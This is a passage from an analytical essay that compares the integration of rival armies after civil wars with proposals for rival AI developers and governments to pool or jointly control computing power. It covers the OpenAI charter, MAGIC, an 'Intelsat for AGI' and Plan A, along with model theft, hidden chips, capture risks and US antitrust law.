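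Other defenders say that mergers have failed because of how people carried them out. Hartzell and Hoddie's review of all the negotiated settlements from 1945 to 1999 implies that a merger without other power-sharing was never likely to do much. Civil War Paths' *Rethinking DDR* recommends equal pay and equal chances of promotion for everyone who joins. It describes how Frelimo's generals in Mozambique were reluctant to accept Renamo's generals as equals, because the two groups had earned their ranks in different ways, but eventually agreed to.

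An article on the political science site Good Authority lists political education among four essentials for turning former enemies into one force, and points to Rwanda's camps for teaching soldiers a shared national identity. Rwanda's army is cohesive, but the article acknowledges that the same programmes helped an increasingly autocratic government stay in power. Licklider cites Rwanda as a case where a strong army in a weak state led to military domination and less democracy. A merger that succeeds militarily may therefore leave civilians worse off.

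The two camps are closer on policy than the titles of their papers suggest. Krebs and Licklider mainly object to foreigners who press mergers on unwilling parties, because the foreigners do not have to live with the results. They also suspect that mergers appeal to outsiders because rebuilding an army looks easier than reforming courts, police and ministries. Licklider still thinks foreigners can help where the army's future is central to the conflict and the parties have chosen a merger themselves, as in Burundi. It may be hard to tell who is unwilling, since a commander who rejects a merger in public may only be holding out for a higher rank.

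## Proposals to pool the computing power of rival AI developers

Companies and governments competing to build artificial intelligence (AI) also face a commitment problem. A developer that slows down to work on safety, or shares its research, may fear that a rival will use the lead against it. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported in July that leading American developers increasingly thought a slowdown might be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to support an international framework for slowing development.

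Some researchers have proposed that rivals share control of compute, the computing power used to train and run AI systems. Training the strongest models takes huge data centres full of specialised chips, which are expensive and hard to hide. If rivals owned these data centres together, or if each could shut them down, none could easily race ahead without the others. Each would have something like the stake that a merged army is supposed to give former rebels in the country's armed forces.

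Nobody writing about AI seems to have compared plans to pool computing power with merging armies. The closest argument is in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which describes two institutes that avoid a race by giving each other partial control of their AI systems. It also suggests that two groups could agree by treaty not to develop AI that would let either dominate the other. Most later proposals draw on nuclear inspections or international scientific and commercial projects, so the comparison with armies is loose.

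### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made the simplest proposal in its 2018 charter on artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do almost any useful work that people can. OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Separate agreements would settle the details in each case.

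A leading developer that believed this promise would have had less reason to rush. But the promise did not guarantee OpenAI any say over the machines or the finished model, so it was closer to disarming than to merging. It also apparently left OpenAI to judge whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to deserve help, so a company that considered itself the most careful developer would never have to help anyone.

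OpenAI's new principles, published in April 2026, leave out the promise, according to Euronews (2026). The charter was still on the company's website in June.

### Who would control a joint project

Later proposals give governments a much larger role. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, proposes an "Intelsat for AGI", named after the international organisation founded in the 1960s to own a global satellite network. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published Plan A, a scenario in which the United States and China audit each other's data centres, as a contributor explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026).

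| | MAGIC | Intelsat for AGI | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main members | Countries that sign a moratorium | The United States and eight allies | The United States and China |
| Machines | The consortium's own closed facilities | Data centres across the founding countries, half of them in the United States | Licensed data centres that both sides can audit |
| Models | Only the consortium may develop advanced AI | Encrypted, with a part held by each founding country | Existing companies train them, and people everywhere can use them |
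| Decisions | World leaders and AI experts judge what is safe | Votes in proportion to investment | Both countries raise a limit on AI capabilities together |

MAGIC's supporters argue that it could take its time because it would have no competitors. *Taking control* (2023) adds a worldwide cap on the compute that anyone else could use. Hausenloy and colleagues set aside whether governments would accept the moratorium and how to enforce it. Those are the hardest questions, because every country would have to give up its own advanced AI work and trust an untested institution. Walter describes much the same problem for rival armies after a civil war.

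A US-led partnership of allies would be easier to start. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes pooling public and private money for a cluster with tens of millions of advanced chips, which would draw 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. The partnership would sit alongside an international inspection agency and an agreement to control chips. Sharing the cost is one of the main reasons for the plan, so it could attract countries that could not build such a cluster themselves. It would do less to reassure China, which would be outside the partnership.

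The Intelsat plan has the most detailed voting rules. The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other founders (Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) would hold 15 percent between them. The plan would reserve 10 percent for countries that agree not to train frontier (most advanced) models outside the project. The other 23 percent would be for sale. The United States could decide most questions alone, but major decisions, such as what goals to give the models or when to deploy them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

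The rule about founders protects the allies better than the rule about votes. Companies could buy shares but not vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and nobody else received those votes, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77, or 67.5 percent, just over two-thirds. It would still need the support of five of its eight allies to reach six founders out of nine. A treaty would therefore have to specify what happens to the votes that companies cannot cast.

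The plan also has physical safeguards meant to stop the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the data centres, and decrypting a model would require the agreement of six founders. The shutdown switches resemble the veto in Bosnia, where any member of the presidency can stop the army from being used. *ARCHES* warns that people who share control might shut a system down so often that it becomes useless, and that a malicious person who gained access to the switch could threaten a society that had come to depend on the system.

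Forethought argues that the United States might accept these limits to share costs, attract foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. The allies could also threaten to withhold chips or the machines that make them, or to build a rival project. In an extreme case, some countries might threaten cyberattacks or strikes on American data centres, because being left behind could mean losing all their power. Fearon's model includes the same reason for attacking early.

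But the allies' bargaining power would probably shrink as the project succeeded. Chips already installed in the United States would keep working even if the Netherlands stopped selling the equipment to make new ones. The allies would therefore need to settle their voting rights and test the safeguards before they delivered most of the hardware.

Plan A would keep the developers separate rather than combine them in a common project. The United States and China would first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which only a few factories can make. They would then use sales records and searches to find the existing chips, and move them to licensed data centres where each side could check what the other was doing. Companies would keep training models there, under a limit that both governments would raise at the same pace. Each side could inspect the other and would be guaranteed roughly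 equal progress.

Another alternative is to share ownership of the companies developing AGI. *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* proposes encouraging people and institutions around the world to buy shares in them, with stronger corporate governance and protection against expropriation. It argues that this is more practical than a new international project if AGI is close. Foreign shareholders would gain from a rival's success, so they would have less reason to fear it. But this is closer to promising former rebels a pension than to giving them a command in the merged army, because shares do not let their owners stop a government from taking over a data centre.

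### Models that people can copy and chips they can hide

Someone who steals a trained model's files gets the whole model, whereas a commander who leaves a merged army can take only the soldiers who will follow. The model's owners may not know that a copy exists. After such a theft, equal shares of the machines would not reliably indicate each side's real power. Running a model takes much less compute than training it, so a thief could make considerable use of the copy with far fewer chips than the project used.

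To prevent theft, the Intelsat plan would encrypt each model and divide it among the founders, though Forethought proposes this only if it is technically feasible. In Plan A, data centres would have such slow outside connections that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These measures would make theft harder, but a single failure could let someone steal a model.

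The inspection technology isn't ready either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) found that the international proposals depend on tools that are not yet reliable enough, such as chips that measure their own use and cryptographic proof of what a developer has trained. Plan A's supporters think suitable monitoring technology would take a year or two to develop, which is a long time if AI is advancing as fast as they expect.

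Even then, some chips would probably stay hidden. The AI Futures Project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of them, leaving 1.5 percent for a secret project. A calculation that takes the full stock two months would take the hidden chips about eleven years. The group concludes that a secret project would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A better training method would shorten that time. A stolen model could let the cheater skip much of the training, so the estimate also depends on the joint project's security.

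The agreement could also make its own collapse more dangerous. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* points out that Plan A would hold back software while compute kept growing, about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If the deal then broke down, both countries would have about 10,000 times as much compute for a new race. That is roughly the increase in training compute between OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-4.

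Plan A's supporters want the compute partly to run AI systems that research how to make more advanced AI safe. They also argue that the two governments must use the agreement quickly, because arms control agreements seldom last. Astral Codex Ten cites the nuclear deal with Iran, which barely lasted two years, and the New START treaty, which expired in 2026. But if agreements are that fragile, building up so much compute under one is risky. A slower build-up would give up some safety research and economic growth, but would leave each side with less compute to race with if the deal failed.

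### Data centres on someone's territory

Joint ownership offers little protection if one government can take the data centres by force. In the Intelsat plan, half of them would be in the United States, which could seize them and try to disable the shutdown switches. Its allies could still switch off the other half and withhold their parts of the encrypted models. This threat should deter an early seizure, but it would be less effective if the United States had already copied a complete model while the project was running it.

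*ARCHES* discusses ways of sharing control in which no single participant can command the whole system. Placing the machines abroad would be another way to stop the strongest member from seizing them. *5 Plan A scenarios* describes Plan A as concentrating compute in countries outside the agreement, with military forces watching. Neither power could then take over the machines by sending in its domestic police. But both powers would depend on the host country, which would have great influence over them if it controlled the electricity supply.

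Military integration also benefits from time to respond, which AI projects may not have. A rebel army that breaks away usually has to fight for months or years to win. If a stolen or secretly trained model could quickly improve itself, the other side might not get the chance to retaliate. That would make a shutdown switch much more valuable than the right to withdraw from the project.

### Could one member capture the project?

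A successful pooled project, such as the proposed Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), would control a technology that everyone else had agreed not to develop. In Zimbabwe, one party took over the merged army within a few years, but its opponents could still flee or seek help abroad. A government or faction that captured MAGIC would face no rival AI project.

The main proponents acknowledge this danger. Forethought lists the concentration and abuse of power among the drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private companies. It replies that democracies in a coalition would demand checks, because each would fear losing power to the others. Few democratic leaders want to become dictators, and it is even less likely that most leaders in a coalition do. *Taking control* argues that MAGIC would bring powerful AI under democratic oversight.

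These are good arguments for an allied project over a purely American one. They are weaker arguments against leaving several private companies to compete under regulation, since those companies can at least limit each other. The Intelsat plan would also give the United States a permanent majority on ordinary decisions, possibly including appointments and contracts. The country could gain a lot of practical control this way without breaking the treaty, so the founders should probably treat senior appointments as major decisions too.

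Plan A has the opposite weakness. *AI 2040*, a critique named after the plan's web address, objects that the plan describes at length how to make compute visible but gives no procedure for making decisions. Mutual audits can let each government see what the other is doing, but they cannot settle a disagreement about whether a new model is safe enough. If China wanted to raise the limit and the United States did not, the deal could break down even if neither side cheated. In Sudan, the generals likewise set dates for signing an agreement before agreeing on who would command the forces.

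### Competition law

Companies that wanted to pool their compute without a treaty would also have to consider competition law. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including some made for good reasons. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) argues that the risk of an investigation may deter AI companies from testing models together, sharing safety information or pooling resources, even when doing so would benefit the public.

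This risk resulted in a lawsuit in September 2026. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, called for a coordinated slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He asked companies to admit outside evaluators, then to agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress. He also called for governments to seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Each company would still train its own models. The leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with him the same day.

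Six days later, four AI subscribers sued the companies in California, seeking to represent paying subscribers across the country. They argue that a joint slowdown would give customers less for their money, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*, an Associated Press report (Huamani, 2026). The plaintiffs object to what they say is a private agreement to replace competition with collective restraint, but not to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking the government for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

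The timing of the executives' statements helps the plaintiffs, but publicly supporting an essay is not obviously an agreement to carry out its proposals. Amodei had also asked the government for a narrow waiver for some conversations about safety, which suggests he thought important details were still undecided. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work on safety.

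AI developers have little prospect of getting a broad antitrust exemption soon. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said "there is no world" in which he would support one for such powerful companies. The Trump administration was similarly hostile, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The head of the Federal Trade Commission, one of the two federal antitrust agencies, doubted the sincerity of companies seeking both more regulation and an exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

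For *AI & Antitrust*, published in November 2026, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat an agreement to slow or coordinate new AI capabilities for safety. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it expects to challenge a plan.

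One expert warned that agencies should not weigh lost competition against safety at all. The expert cited a 1978 case in which the Supreme Court rejected the National Society of Professional Engineers' defence that it had stopped its members from competing on price because cheap engineering would be unsafe. Another expert thought ordinary law could already accommodate an organisation that set safety standards. A third preferred direct regulation, because the leading developers had shown that they lacked the incentives to prevent harm themselves.

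Companies have had less official guidance on cooperating with competitors since the Biden administration withdrew the general guidelines at the end of its term. In February 2026 the antitrust agencies asked what new guidance they should issue, according to ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026). In response, ICLE, a research centre on law and economics, proposed a safe harbour for joint research by companies with a combined market share of up to 25 percent. That might protect a venture between smaller developers, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would almost certainly exceed that limit.

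The Chamber did not ask about shared data centres, which raise a somewhat different problem. A joint cluster could let companies do research that none could afford alone, and they could still compete with the models they trained on it. A project that also barred its members from training models elsewhere would be much harder to defend legally, but that ban would assure each company that the others were not racing ahead in private. Leaving everyone free to compete would make the project legally safer but do little about the commitment problem.

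Governments can avoid much of this antitrust difficulty by setting the limits themselves, because companies that obey a law do not need a private agreement with their competitors. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) proposed legislation in November that would include risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. The Intelsat plan would rest on a treaty that gives governments most of the ownership and all the votes. Antitrust law is therefore mainly an obstacle to companies that want to pool their compute on their own, while a government project would need political support that does not yet exist.
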